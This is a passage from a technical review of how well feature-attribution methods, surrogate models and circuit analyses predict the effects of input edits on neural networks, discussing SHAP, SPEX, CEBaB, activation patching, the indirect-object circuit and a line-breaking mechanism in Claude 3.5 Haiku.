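With a slope of 3 and β = 2, a step of 0.5 changes the output by between 1.25 and 1.75, while a step of 3 changes it by between 0 and 18. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could report such a stability guarantee with the explanation. For a large network, the developer would first have to establish the guarantee, and a bound on β computed from the weights could easily be too loose to be useful.

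"Informative" is also a weak standard, because any reduction in complexity counts, however small. So a "yes" in the table does not mean the explanation predicts the effect of a particular edit well.

### What scores of zero can show

Both methods give zero to features that the function ignores, so a non-zero score proves that the function depends on the feature somewhere, though not necessarily near x. A zero score at a single input proves very little, as the example at x = 2 showed.

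Averaging SHAP scores over a whole dataset does not fully solve this. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) constructs a function of two features whose data lie on a ring. The first feature's SHAP score is zero at every point on the ring, although the output varies with that feature. SHAP mixes feature values from different inputs, which produces points off the ring, and the function's values at those points cancel the feature's effect on the score.

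To fix this, they shuffle each column of the data independently, so that any value of one feature can occur with any value of another, and compute the scores on the shuffled data. They prove that a feature's score is zero at every point in this extended set of combinations if and only if the function ignores the feature on that set. If the outputs lie between 0 and 1 and the feature's average absolute score is at most ε, some function that does not use the feature matches the model with a mean squared error below d²ε.

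It follows that if we take a shuffled input and replace the feature's value with another drawn at random, the mean squared change in the output is below 2d²ε. With d = 10 features and ε = 0.0001, the root-mean-square change is less than about 0.14. With ε = 0.01, the limit is about 1.4, which is too large to constrain outputs between 0 and 1. The guarantee is also an average over shuffled inputs, many of which may be unrealistic.

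### The cost of asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues argue that running the model repeatedly can work better than many complex attribution methods once a researcher has specified what she wants to know. Testing one edit to one input takes two runs, whereas computing exact SHAP scores for 20 features requires computing v(S) for about a million sets of features, and each v(S) is an average over reference inputs. Practitioners therefore usually approximate the scores.

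Testing a claim about a whole neighbourhood takes more model runs. Suppose a model behaves differently only inside a region that spans a tenth of the neighbourhood's width in each of four features. One random input in 10,000 falls inside the region, so 20,000 runs have about an 86% chance of finding it. If the region is centred on a corner of the neighbourhood, only a sixteenth of it lies inside the neighbourhood, and the chance falls to about 12%. With ten features, even a region entirely inside the neighbourhood would contain only one random input in ten billion.

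### Methods outside the theorem

The researcher in the impossibility theorem sees only attribution scores. Models A and B in the proof have the same scores but compute different functions, so their parameters must differ. Someone who reads weights, activations or circuits might therefore tell them apart. Integrated Gradients gives identical scores to any two networks that compute the same function, so its scores cannot reflect differences in how the networks compute it.

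Bilodeau and colleagues also leave open whether their theorem extends to the conditional version of SHAP, which draws the missing features from inputs that match the fixed ones. This avoids many impossible combinations of features, but the conditional distributions are hard to estimate, so most software uses the version the theorem covers.

The theorem therefore leaves open whether circuit analysis or activation-reading methods can distinguish A from B. To do so, a researcher would have to find the part of the network that controls the output near x and work out how it responds to the edit.

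## Experiments that compare attribution scores with measured input edits

The impossibility theorem describes the worst case over a class of models. For one trained network, a researcher can test the attribution scores by editing some inputs, measuring how much the output changes, and comparing that with the change the scores imply. Some tests check only whether the scores rank the features correctly, while others check whether they predict the size of a change.

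### Two words that carry the same information

Suppose a sentiment classifier is given a review that contains the words "superb" and "wonderful". The log-odds of "positive", ln(p/(1 − p)), are 2 (p = 88%) if at least one of these words is present and 0 (p = 50%) if neither is. Removing one word therefore doesn't change the log-odds, but removing both lowers them by 2.

In the Shapley calculation, the first word added contributes 2 and the second contributes 0, so each word scores 1 when averaged over both orders. The scores add up to 2, which is the correct drop for removing both words. But if we read each score as the effect of removing that word alone, we predict a drop of 1 when the actual drop is 0.

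Suppose instead that a classifier's log-odds rise from 0 to 2 only when both words are present. The Shapley scores are also 1 and 1, but removing either word lowers the log-odds by 2. Removing a word with a score of 1 can therefore leave the log-odds unchanged or lower them by 2.

Leave-one-out, which measures the effect of removing each word separately, gives both redundant words a score of 0. These scores correctly predict the effect of removing either word alone, but not of removing both. No pair of scores that we add together can be right in every case. If a and b are 1 when a word is present and 0 when it is absent, the first classifier computes 2a + 2b − 2ab and the second computes 2ab. A negative coefficient on the interaction term ab indicates that the words are redundant, and a positive one indicates that they work together.

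### Tests of the order alone

A deletion curve tests a ranking of features:

1. Rank the features by score.
2. Remove the top feature, for example by greying out a pixel or masking a word, and run the model.
3. Remove the next feature as well, run the model again, and continue down the ranking.
4. Plot the probability of the original answer against the number of features removed, and compute the area under the curve.

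A small area under the deletion curve means that the top-ranked features mattered. An insertion curve starts from a blank input and adds features in the same order, so a large area is better. Multiplying every score by 100 would leave both curves unchanged.

In the redundant example, suppose the review also contains a filler word that adds 0.1 to the log-odds. Shapley scores rank the two important words first, and removing them lowers the log-odds by 2. Leave-one-out ranks the filler word first, and removing its top two words lowers the log-odds by only 0.1. Shapley scores do better on this test, even though only leave-one-out correctly predicted the effect of removing a single word.

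Hooker and colleagues worried in 2019 that a network's accuracy might fall on images with grey patches because it had never seen such patches in training. In their test, remove-and-retrain, they removed the pixels that an attribution method ranked highest from every training and test image, trained a new network on the altered images, and measured its accuracy. Several popular methods, including Integrated Gradients, did no better than choosing pixels at random.

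That is a poor result for the rankings, but the retrained network is not the target model. A new classifier trained on reviews without "superb" could learn to rely on "wonderful", even if the original classifier ignored "wonderful". Remove-and-retrain measures how much useful information the deletions leave in the data, not how the original network responds to an edit.

### A recent ranking test on transformers

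Researchers still use deletion tests. *TensorLens* (Atad, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026) uses them to evaluate a method that condenses a whole transformer into one linear map. The method runs the network on an input and records its attention weights, its normalisation factors and the ratio of output to input at each activation function. With these held fixed, every remaining step is linear, so the steps combine into a single map from the input vectors to the output vectors. A token's score comes from the part of the map that connects it to the output.

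They masked up to 30% of the tokens, highest scores first, and measured how far the network's final vector moved. They compared their method with eight ways of combining attention patterns, using the area under the curve of movement against the share of tokens masked, where larger is better. On BERT, the area was above 0.158 for the best version of their method and below 0.09 for every attention-based method. On a 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 model trained to classify sentiment, it was 0.049 for their method and 0.024 for the best alternative.

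The advantage disappeared on three models that predict the next token. For these models, the table shows the area under the curve for the change in the probability of the originally predicted token.

| Model | Best TensorLens version | Best average of attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.147 | 0.148 |
| Pico-570M | 0.129 | 0.129 |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.143 | 0.144 |

Atad and colleagues suggest that such models respond mainly to nearby tokens, which would make the test less informative. If so, masking the most recent tokens first might work about as well as masking by attribution score, and would have been a useful comparison. The models are also small, with about a billion parameters or fewer.

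Atad and colleagues also prove a bound on the map's error for an edited input. If F is the network, T the map computed at input X, and ε the edit, the error is at most

‖T‖ · ‖ε‖ + ‖F(X + ε) − F(X)‖

The second term is the actual change in the output. Always predicting "no change" gives an error equal to that term alone, so the bound does not show that the map predicts the effects of edits any better than this constant prediction does.

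Another of their experiments is closer to forecasting. They averaged the maps from three examples of a relation, such as the one between occupations and workplaces, and used the average map to predict Pythia-1B's answer for a new subject. These predictions matched the model's top answer more often than those of an earlier linear method on most relations, although both methods were near chance on some, such as guessing the age of people in an occupation. The comparison somewhat favored their method, because they applied the earlier one to input vectors rather than to the intermediate activations it was designed for.

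### Tests of predicted size

Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, is the average squared difference between the predicted and measured changes:

infidelity = average over edits of (predicted change − measured change)²

Infidelity defines the predicted change as each feature's score multiplied by the amount the edit changes that feature, added up over all features. For Shapley scores, the predicted change from removing words is the sum of those words' scores. In the redundant example, the errors are 1, 1 and 0 for removing the first word, the second word and both, so the infidelity is 0.67. The best possible pair of scores, 0.67 for each word, still has an infidelity of 0.44. The result also depends on which edits are tested. Shapley scores have zero infidelity if the test only removes both words together, as do leave-one-out scores if it only removes one word at a time.

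Sensitivity-n, from Ancona and colleagues (2018), requires the scores of any n features to add up to the change in output when all n are removed. The Shapley scores of the redundant words meet this requirement for n = 2 but not for n = 1. Scores for real networks seldom meet it exactly, so researchers remove many random sets of n features and report the correlation between the summed scores and the measured changes. This correlation does not depend on the scale of the summed scores.

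In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) use the linear datamodeling score, which Park and colleagues introduced for tracing predictions back to training data. They remove random sets of sentences from the documents supplied with a question and add up the attribution scores of the sentences that remain. They then compute the rank correlation between these sums and the probabilities that the model gives to its original response. A deletion curve tests how the scores rank features, whereas this correlation tests how they rank many edits by the resulting probability, but not whether they predict the size of any change.

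R² on held-out edits does depend on the size of the predictions. It is 1 when they are perfect, 0 when they are only as accurate as always predicting the average output, and negative when they are worse than that. The table shows the results of these tests for the Shapley scores of the redundant words.

| Test | What it checks | Result for Shapley scores of 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion curve | Order of features | Both important words come first |
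| Infidelity | Size of changes | 0.67 (0 is perfect) |
| Sensitivity-n, exact | Size of changes | Met for n = 2, not for n = 1 |
| Sensitivity-n, as a correlation | Size of changes, up to a common scale | Undefined here, because all sets of equal size have the same effect |
| Linear datamodeling score | Order of edits | 0.82 (1 is perfect) |
| R² over all four versions of the review | Size of outputs | 0.33 (1 is perfect) |

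A score of 0.82 looks good for a method that gets both single removals wrong.

### When adding up effects is enough

ContextCite gets its scores from a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the target model on edited versions of one input. Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove random sets of sentences, record the log-odds of the original response each time, and fit a linear regression that pushes most weights to zero. Each remaining weight estimates how much including the corresponding sentence changes the log-odds.

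A linear surrogate can work well with few model runs. In one example, a response about the weather in Antarctica, the context had 98 sentences and the surrogate needed only 32 runs. It worked well because two sentences accounted for most of the response, and removing both had about the same effect as the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

It would work less well if two retrieved documents stated the same fact, because the sentences would be redundant. Cohen-Wang and colleagues support using few sentences by showing that usually only a small number are "relevant", meaning that removing the sentence changes the probability of the response by a factor of at least two. By that criterion, two sentences that each supply the answer would both count as irrelevant, because removing either one leaves the other in place.

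### Surrogates that include interactions

With n features, there are 2^n sets of features, and a complete surrogate would need a term for each one. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) assumes that only a few of these terms matter and that each involves only a few features. It chooses which words to mask using an error-correcting code of the kind used for noisy communication channels. Each large term then produces a recognisable pattern in the model's outputs, from which a decoding algorithm can identify the term's features without trying every combination.

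They measured R² on 10,000 random maskings of each input. The tasks were classifying film reviews, answering arithmetic questions about a paragraph (DROP), and answering questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles (HotpotQA).

| Task and input length | SPEX | Best scores without interactions | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | −0.25 |
| Reviews, 256–511 words | 0.76 | 0.62 | −6.77 |
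| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | −0.07 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.44 | −5.29 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

Including interactions between features clearly improves the predictions, though by much less on some long inputs. SHAP predicts poorly because its scores have to add up to the total change in output, which doesn't ensure a good fit on partly masked inputs. On inputs short enough for regression to fit every pairwise interaction, regression came close to SPEX, and it did slightly better on HotpotQA inputs of 32 to 63 sentences (0.59 against 0.57).

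Kang and colleagues also report an R² of 1.00 on reviews of 8 to 15 words, but this hardly counts as prediction, because the surrogate had probably been fitted to most of the maskings they tested it on. An 11-word review has only 2,048 possible maskings, and their sampling plan for reviews of that length specifies about 16,000 samples.

For the longer reviews, an R² of 0.76 also does not measure how well the surrogate predicts the effect of removing one word from a complete review, because it is calculated on texts with about half their words removed. Random masking of a 300-word review nearly always removes between 125 and 175 words. A surrogate can fit such texts fairly well and still be wrong about a single-word edit. The best linear fit to the two redundant words has an R² of 0.67, but it predicts a drop of 1 when only one of them is removed, which does not change the output.

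SPEX also required a lot of computation, using about 35,000 runs for each review of 216 to 466 words. For a 265-word review, that many runs would be enough to directly measure the effect of every possible removal of one or two words.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold. Butler and colleagues found that large interactions usually build on smaller ones, so if a combination of three words matters, the pairs within it tend to matter too. Boosted decision trees, which add up the predictions of many small trees, learn this structure from relatively few examples, so they fit such trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs and then extract the interactions from the trees. About 200 terms were enough to match the accuracy of the full surrogate.

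ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more accurate than a linear surrogate on 1,000 held-out maskings per input, averaged across the data sets. It kept improving with more runs, while the linear surrogate stopped improving. ProxySPEX's trees did poorly in simulations where large interactions did not build on smaller ones. The language models in these experiments had at most 8 billion parameters. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) notes that researchers have tested SPEX on only a handful of data sets.

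In one case study, Kang and colleagues changed the trolley problem so that the trolley is heading away from the five people, and added a sentence saying that pulling the lever might cause strain because "you" haven't stretched. Llama 3.2 3B gave the correct answer, not to pull the lever, only 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the added sentence, although the sentence is a reason for the correct answer, while SHAP gave positive scores to many of the later words. Deleting the sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%, as the SPEX scores implied. This is a single case, but the edited prompt is one that somebody might actually write.

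### Inputs the model has never seen

Removing words or pixels usually produces inputs unlike anything in the training data. Hase, Xie and Bansal argued in 2021 that this undermines both the scores and the tests. Training on ordinary reviews does little to determine a network's output when half the words are blank, so that output depends partly on the random parameter values from which training started. Two networks that agree on every ordinary review could therefore receive different scores. A drop in log-odds after a deletion might also come from the unusual text rather than the missing word.

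Hase and colleagues proposed training the target model on inputs with missing features as well as complete ones, so that inputs with deletions resemble its training data. This works well for someone building a model, but it changes the model, so it can't be used to study one already in use. They also found that some ways of removing features produce more unusual inputs than others, which is a reason to choose the replacement carefully.

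Another solution is to make edits that leave ordinary text. Deleting whole sentences, as ContextCite does, usually leaves readable text, although a later sentence may refer to a missing one. Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, replace a token with the one whose input vector is most similar. But tokens with similar vectors can differ in meaning. In their BERT model, the token closest to "ashamed" is "embarrassed", but the next closest is "proud". They measured how far such swaps move the network's internal vectors, but did not test whether attribution scores predict the change in its output.

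Researchers can also keep the unusual inputs and limit their claims to them. A network's response to half-masked reviews is a real property of the network, and the R² of SPEX measures how well a surrogate predicts that response. The objection applies when someone uses that result to predict how the network's output will change if a person rewrites a sentence.

### Edits written by people

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, paid people to rewrite restaurant reviews instead of masking text. Each rewrite had to change what the review said about the food, service, ambiance or noise, and leave everything else as it was. For example, a writer might change "excellent lobster" to "terrible lobster" but keep the remarks about the decor and the rude waiter. Writers could also be asked to remove any mention of the food. Five people checked each rewrite, and five rated the overall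 sentiment of each text from one to five stars. The resulting collection has 15,089 texts, based on 2,299 original reviews.

The target models are classifiers that predict the star rating. For each pair of reviews, Abraham and colleagues measure the edit's effect on every rating by subtracting the classifier's output on the first review from its output on the second. They compute the distance between this effect and the one an explanation method predicts, and average the distances over all pairs.

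Suppose the edit to the lobster lowers the probability of four stars by 0.5 and raises that of two stars by 0.5. A method that predicts changes of −0.3 and +0.3 is wrong by 0.2 on each, so the Euclidean distance between the predicted and actual changes is 0.28. Abraham and colleagues used three distance measures, which give different weight to the direction and size of the effect, and got broadly similar results with all three.

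They compared the explanation methods with simple predictors that do not look inside the classifier. One finds another original review with the aspect labels the edited review is supposed to have, runs the classifier on it, and uses that output as its prediction for the edited review. For the lobster edit, it would look for a review that criticises the food and the service but praises the decor. Another takes the average difference in output between reviews that praise the food and reviews that criticise it, and predicts that difference for every review.

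Most of the explanation methods could not beat a simple baseline at predicting how the classifier's output would change. Access to the classifier's internals did not by itself improve the predictions. Some of the methods had full access to its weights, and one, CausaLM, trained a modified copy of the classifier's language model to remove a concept from its representations.

The failure may come partly from how scores are translated into predictions. TCAV, for instance, finds a direction in the network's activations that corresponds to a concept such as food quality, and measures the slope of the output in that direction. In the version that Abraham and colleagues tested, the result depends on the concept and the review but not on the concept's new value, so TCAV predicts the same effect whether an edit calls the food terrible or removes any mention of it. These edits can lead to quite different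 ratings.

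## Circuit analyses whose predictions were tried on constructed inputs

A circuit analysis is more specific than a single concept direction of the kind TCAV finds, because it describes which components respond to which parts of the input and how they combine to produce the output. If the description is correct, a researcher should be able to use it to construct an input that misleads the network and predict the error before running the network. Several groups have tested such predictions, although researchers usually test circuits by changing activations rather than the input.

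### Swapping activations

The most common test is activation patching:

1. Run the network on a prompt and record a number that summarises its output, such as how much it prefers one answer to another.
2. Run it on a second prompt that differs in some chosen way, and save the activations.
3. Run the first prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the saved one and let the later layers recompute.
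4. Measure how far the output moved.

Suppose a toy network computes max(0, x1 − 1) + x1·x2, with a separate unit for each term. It returns 0.5 at (0.5, 1) and 3 at (2, 1). Patching the first unit's value from the second run into the first run gives 1.5. The patch changes the output by 1, but editing the input changes it by 2.5, because the edit also changes the second unit. Patching both units would reproduce the whole change, but the researcher has to run the edited input to get the values to patch.

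Interchange interventions use the same swap to test a whole algorithm. In Geiger and colleagues' causal abstraction framework, the researcher writes down an algorithm with named intermediate variables and matches each variable to some part of the network's activations. She then takes two inputs and works out what the algorithm would return for the first if one variable had its value from the second. She makes the matching swap inside the network and checks whether its output agrees with the algorithm's. For the toy function, the variable might be "the amount by which x1 exceeds 1". The algorithm and the patched network both return 1.5, so the hypothesis passes on this pair.

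*Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) cites a critique by Sutter and colleagues, who found that such tests can be too easy to pass unless researchers restrict how they match variables to activations. A flexible enough matching can do part of the computation itself.

### Why a patch does not settle what an edit will do

The result of a patch depends on where the replacement activation comes from. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", which it completes with "Yahoo". They replaced the output of the first layer's feed-forward network at the last position with its output from the prompt "Cologne Carnival can be found in", and "Yahoo" fell from first to 95th among the model's predictions. This component ranked first out of 24 by the effect of swapping, but between 9th and 13th by three standard measures of importance, one of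 which sets the component's output to zero.

The effect of patching the component from a second prompt was measured as the mean squared change in the output divided by twice the output's variance. It was 0.214 when the second prompt asked about a different subject and a different relation, 0.172 when only the relation differed, and 0.081 when only the subject differed. The last number is the relevant one for predicting what happens when one company is replaced with another in the same sentence. Patching with random prompts would make the component look far more important for that edit than it is.

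Approximations to patching are also accurate only over a limited range. Testing every component takes many runs, so researchers often estimate a patch's effect from the output's slope. Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez (2026), in *Transformer Field Theory*, checked such estimates on GPT-2 models by adding vectors of increasing length to the activations. At the site they examined most closely, the relative error was mostly below 20% at moderate lengths and grew at greater lengths.

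They then ran the network on two real prompts, "The capital of Spain is" and "The capital of France is", subtracted the first prompt's activation at the last position from the second's, and added the difference to the Spain run. Across 20 pairs like this, the slope predicted the shift from one capital to the other well when they added the difference near the end of the network. Adding it in early layers had little effect, presumably because information about the country had not yet reached the last position. This is close to predicting the effect of an input edit, but it isn't a forecast, because computing the difference requires running the network on the edited prompt.

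Researchers also have to decide how much of a network's performance a circuit should recover. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports that, for one language task, a circuit needed about 4,000 of a model's 32,491 internal connections to recover 90% of the performance, and about 16,000, or half, to recover 95%. An edit to the input could easily act through some of the additional 12,000 or so connections that the smaller circuit leaves out. The choice of data matters too. Kissane and colleagues found a refusal feature on chat-formatted text but could not carry it over to web text.

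### The indirect-object circuit

The task in that comparison comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues concluded that it does so by elimination. It finds the names, drops the one that occurs twice and returns the one that is left. Three groups of attention heads do most of this:

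- Duplicate-token heads detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. Another group, the induction heads, supplies the same information by a different route.
- S-inhibition heads carry this information to the last position, where it reduces the attention that later heads give to "John".
- Name-mover heads, which now attend mostly to "Mary", copy that name to the output.

The researchers traced these steps with a narrow form of patching that replaces a head's output only in the input to one chosen later component. They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the log probability of the right name minus that of the wrong one. When they replaced all activations outside the circuit with averages, the circuit retained 87% of the full network's logit difference.

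Other checks went less well. Switching off all three name-mover heads lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads compensated. Wang and colleagues also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the whole network differently. The largest gap they found was 87% of the original logit difference.

They then used the circuit to construct misleading inputs. If the network finds the recipient by eliminating the repeated name, repeating the recipient's name as well should cause errors. They wrote passages in which John and Mary go to a store, a middle sentence mentions Mary again ("Mary had a good day"), and John then gives someone a bottle of milk. Any extra sentence might cause errors, so in a control set the middle sentence named John instead.

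| Prompts | Average logit difference | Wrong name ahead of the right one |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of the giver (control) | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of the recipient | 1.23 | 23.4% |

The predicted direction was correct, and the control rules out the extra sentence as the cause. Someone who knew only that language models tend to repeat names they have seen often would probably have guessed the opposite, that another "Mary" makes "Mary" more likely. However, Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, given enough effort.

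They did not predict the size of the effect. Taken literally, the elimination rule removes both names and favors neither, so the logit difference should be about zero and the wrong name should score higher half the time. The wrong name scored higher in less than a quarter of cases.

### Two readings of the same circuit

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) examined this mismatch in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They wrote prompts that mention the recipient twice or three times and measured the logit difference for the whole network and for the circuit alone.

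| Mentions of the recipient | Whole network | Circuit alone | Circuit as a share of network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

"Mary" is the most repeated name, with three mentions, so a rule that drops the most repeated name should wrongly return "John". But the network still gave "Mary" about 3.4 times the probability of "John" (a logit difference of 1.23). The rule therefore overestimated the effect of the repetition. The circuit alone underestimated it, doing as well with three mentions as with one, while the whole network lost about two thirds of its logit difference.

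Nainani and colleagues traced the isolated circuit's success to the method of isolating it, which replaces the activity on every path outside the circuit with an average. The replaced paths include those through which a repeated "Mary" would reach the duplicate-token heads, so the isolated circuit can detect only that "John" is repeated, and it always suppresses "John". In the whole network, one of the main S-inhibition heads divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John".

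Cutting those paths did little harm on the original prompts because "Mary" occurred only once, so the paths had no repetition to carry. The toy function's first unit looked irrelevant at (0.5, 0) for the same reason. A path that is inactive on the data used to find a circuit will look unimportant, but editing the input can activate it.

When Nainani and colleagues searched for circuits again using the new prompts, they found all the same heads plus some extra connections. The overlap in connections with the original circuit was 92% for two mentions and 85% for three. They take this as evidence that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. That is fair for the components, but predicting the effect of this edit required the connections missing from the original circuit.

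### Failures on ordinary inputs

A circuit and its network can disagree on ordinary prompts as well as misleading ones. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for the ordinary inputs on which three published circuits differed most from their networks. The three were the indirect-object circuit, one that completes a range of years with a later year ("The war lasted from the year 1741 to 17"), and one that names the next undescribed parameter in the documentation of a Python function.

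For each task they took 1,000 prompts and 1,000 replacement prompts and combined them into a million pairs. In each pair, the circuit processed the first prompt while every connection outside it carried activations from the second. They compared the output with the whole network's using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical:

Σ p(token) × ln( p(token) / q(token) )

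Here p is the network's probability for a token and q is the circuit's.

| Circuit | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python parameters | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

A divergence of 5.15 means that the circuit typically gives the tokens the network favours about 170 times less probability than the network does. That is a poor match even on average, but the test was harsher than the one researchers had used to find the indirect-object circuit. The replacement prompt in that earlier test differed only in its names, whereas here it could also mention a different place and object, so everything outside the circuit carried misleading information about those too.

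The worst cases for the indirect-object circuit often involved a kiss or a necklace. The elimination rule uses only the names, so replacing "drink" with "necklace" should not affect the choice between them. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that components outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic. But the divergence covers every possible next token, so it could be large because the network gives a high probability to a word such as "her", even if the relative probabilities of the two names are unchanged. Checking this would require measuring the logit difference for each object, and the data set contains only eight objects.

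The later-year circuit did better, and its most likely answer matched the network's even in its ten worst cases. In most of those cases, the prompt had a late starting year, such as 94, which leaves few valid answers, and the replacement prompt had a year ending in 01, which leaves almost all answers valid. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso note that one could have predicted this pattern, but they describe it after seeing the results.

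Their method can also limit how often a circuit fails. Suppose a researcher measures the divergence on 1,049 independent random inputs and takes the 99.5th percentile. With 95% confidence, at least 99% of inputs from the same distribution have a divergence no larger than that value. Covering 99.9% of inputs with 99.9% confidence takes about 31,000 samples. A forecaster could use this limit to judge how far to trust the circuit on similar prompts, but it does not apply to objects or sentence patterns outside the distribution.

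### Patterns read from weights

A description that comes from the weights alone doesn't depend on a choice of prompts. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, made such descriptions possible by changing the architecture. A standard feed-forward layer passes each sum through a function with a bend. Their bilinear layer multiplies the input by two matrices and then multiplies the two results together, entry by entry. Each output is then a sum of products of two inputs, like the toy function's x1·x2, and one can rewrite it as

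output = Σ λ_i (v_i · x)²

A researcher can compute the patterns v_i and their strengths λ_i from the weights alone. In a handwritten-digit classifier, each pattern can be displayed as an image. The strongest patterns for the digit 5 respond to its horizontal top stroke.

For a network with one such layer, the formula gives the exact effect of any edit δ, however large:

change = Σ λ_i [ 2(v_i · x)(v_i · δ) + (v_i · δ)² ]

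If a pattern has strength 2 and an edit raises its match with the image from 0.5 to 0.8, the output rises by 2 × (0.8² − 0.5²) = 0.78. Using only the slope at 0.5 would predict a rise of 0.60. Circuit analyses seldom predict the size of a change this precisely.

Because of the square, an image that matches the negative of a pattern produces the same output as one that matches the pattern itself. Pearce and colleagues checked this on a puzzle from an interpretability contest, in which a classifier returns "true" for images similar to either a particular handwritten 1 or its photographic negative. They trained a bilinear network on the task and found one dominant pattern in the weights that computed this similarity. Anyone who examined that pattern could have predicted that inverting the target image would leave the answer at "true". However, the puzzle's solution was already public, so this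 was not a blind prediction.

They also used the patterns to construct adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a classifier give a wrong answer. In networks trained without added noise, the strongest patterns put weight on outlying pixels. This implies that the networks are sensitive to pixels that should not matter, and editing those pixels would test this.

The formula is exact only when it includes every pattern, but the digit classifier has hundreds for each digit and people can read only a few. Keeping only a handful lowered accuracy by about 0.01%, but that figure comes from ordinary test images. An edit along one of the discarded patterns could change the output in a way that the shortened formula would not predict at all.

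Depth is a greater obstacle because each bilinear layer doubles the degree of the polynomial that the network computes. Ten layers in a row compute a polynomial of degree 1,024, even without attention and normalisation. Pearce and colleagues instead analysed single layers of a language model, and found a small circuit that reverses the sentiment of the predicted next word when the current word is "not".

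### A line break that the model misses

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied a much larger network, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When Haiku continues a text whose lines all have about the same width, it breaks its own lines to match. This is difficult because the model receives tokens and has no direct information about how many characters each one contains.

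In their account, early attention heads add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break. Other heads, called boundary heads, compare this count with the width of the earlier lines and respond when the current line is nearly full. Later components compare the remaining space with the length of the word the model is about to write, and raise the probability of a line break if the word won't fit.

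The main example from Gurnee and colleagues has lines of at most 50 characters and ends with "element with atomic number 13, also called". The next word, "aluminum", would make the line 51 characters long, and the model gives a line break a probability of 0.79. If the atomic number is changed to 50, the next word is "tin", which fits on the line, so the model should write it. Gurnee and colleagues also replaced the model's internal estimate of the character count with the average activation for other counts, and the probability of a line break changed accordingly.

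To construct a misleading input, Gurnee and colleagues looked at what the character-counting heads do in other kinds of text. These heads normally attend from one line break to the previous one. In listings of code changes, they sometimes attend instead to the string "@@", which marks a place where it might make sense to restart the count. The researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line. The heads then attended to "@@" as well as to the previous line break, and the model no longer predicted the line break as it had before. The insertion also misled the model when it was asked directly which of two texts was shorter.

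The researchers had predicted that "@@" would disrupt the line break, but not by how much. To see whether any odd string would do the same, they inserted 180 other two-character sequences in the same places. Most had a moderate effect and left the line break as the most likely next token. A few, mostly strings that occur in code or as separators, disrupted it about as much as "@@" did. The successful prediction is more impressive because a random pair of characters would rarely have worked. But someone who hadn't looked inside the model might also have guessed that code symbols would confuse a model laying out prose.

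Gurnee and colleagues also found that strings which drew more of the heads' attention tended to disrupt the line break more. This supports their explanation but isn't a forecast, because measuring how much attention a string draws requires running the model on the edited prompt. A forecast would have to estimate the attention from the weights, or from the heads' behaviour on other texts, as they did for "@@".

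The account also doesn't predict the effects of some simple edits, because Gurnee and colleagues leave open how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines. It might use the longest width or an average that favours recent lines. Shortening one line near the top of the text would have no effect in the first case, unless that line was the longest, and a small effect in the second. Trying this edit would help decide between them.

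### Counting the misses

Wang and colleagues report testing one kind of misleading passage, with a control. Gurnee and colleagues report testing one string on two kinds of task. Both groups describe reasoning from the mechanism to the input, but neither group says how many predictions it made, so we can't work out a success rate. We also can't tell from a paper written after the experiments which ideas came before the results.

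The number of attempts matters because a constructed input can succeed by luck. Suppose one unusual edit in ten disrupts a behaviour for reasons unrelated to the proposed mechanism. A researcher who tries ten edits then has a 65% chance of at least one success, and one who tries twenty has an 88% chance. If the paper reports only the success, it looks like a confirmed prediction. This can happen without dishonesty, because an edit that does nothing makes an uninteresting figure and is easy to blame on a badly chosen example.

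Published failures are informative for the same reason. Nainani and colleagues reported that the network still favoured the right name on prompts where the elimination rule should fail completely, which exposed the missing connections. Gurnee and colleagues reported that they made little progress when they first tried to understand line breaking with probes and patching alone, partly because they were probing for quantities that the model doesn't represent separately.

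The experiment with the 180 inserted strings would need only a small change to become a proper test. Before running any of the strings, the researchers could use the counting heads' weights to rank them by how strongly the heads should attend to each. For comparison, someone who knows only which strings are common in code would rank them too. The researchers could then check which ranking better matched the model's responses, and each wrong prediction based on the mechanism would count against it.

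## Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar data from internals seen on familiar data

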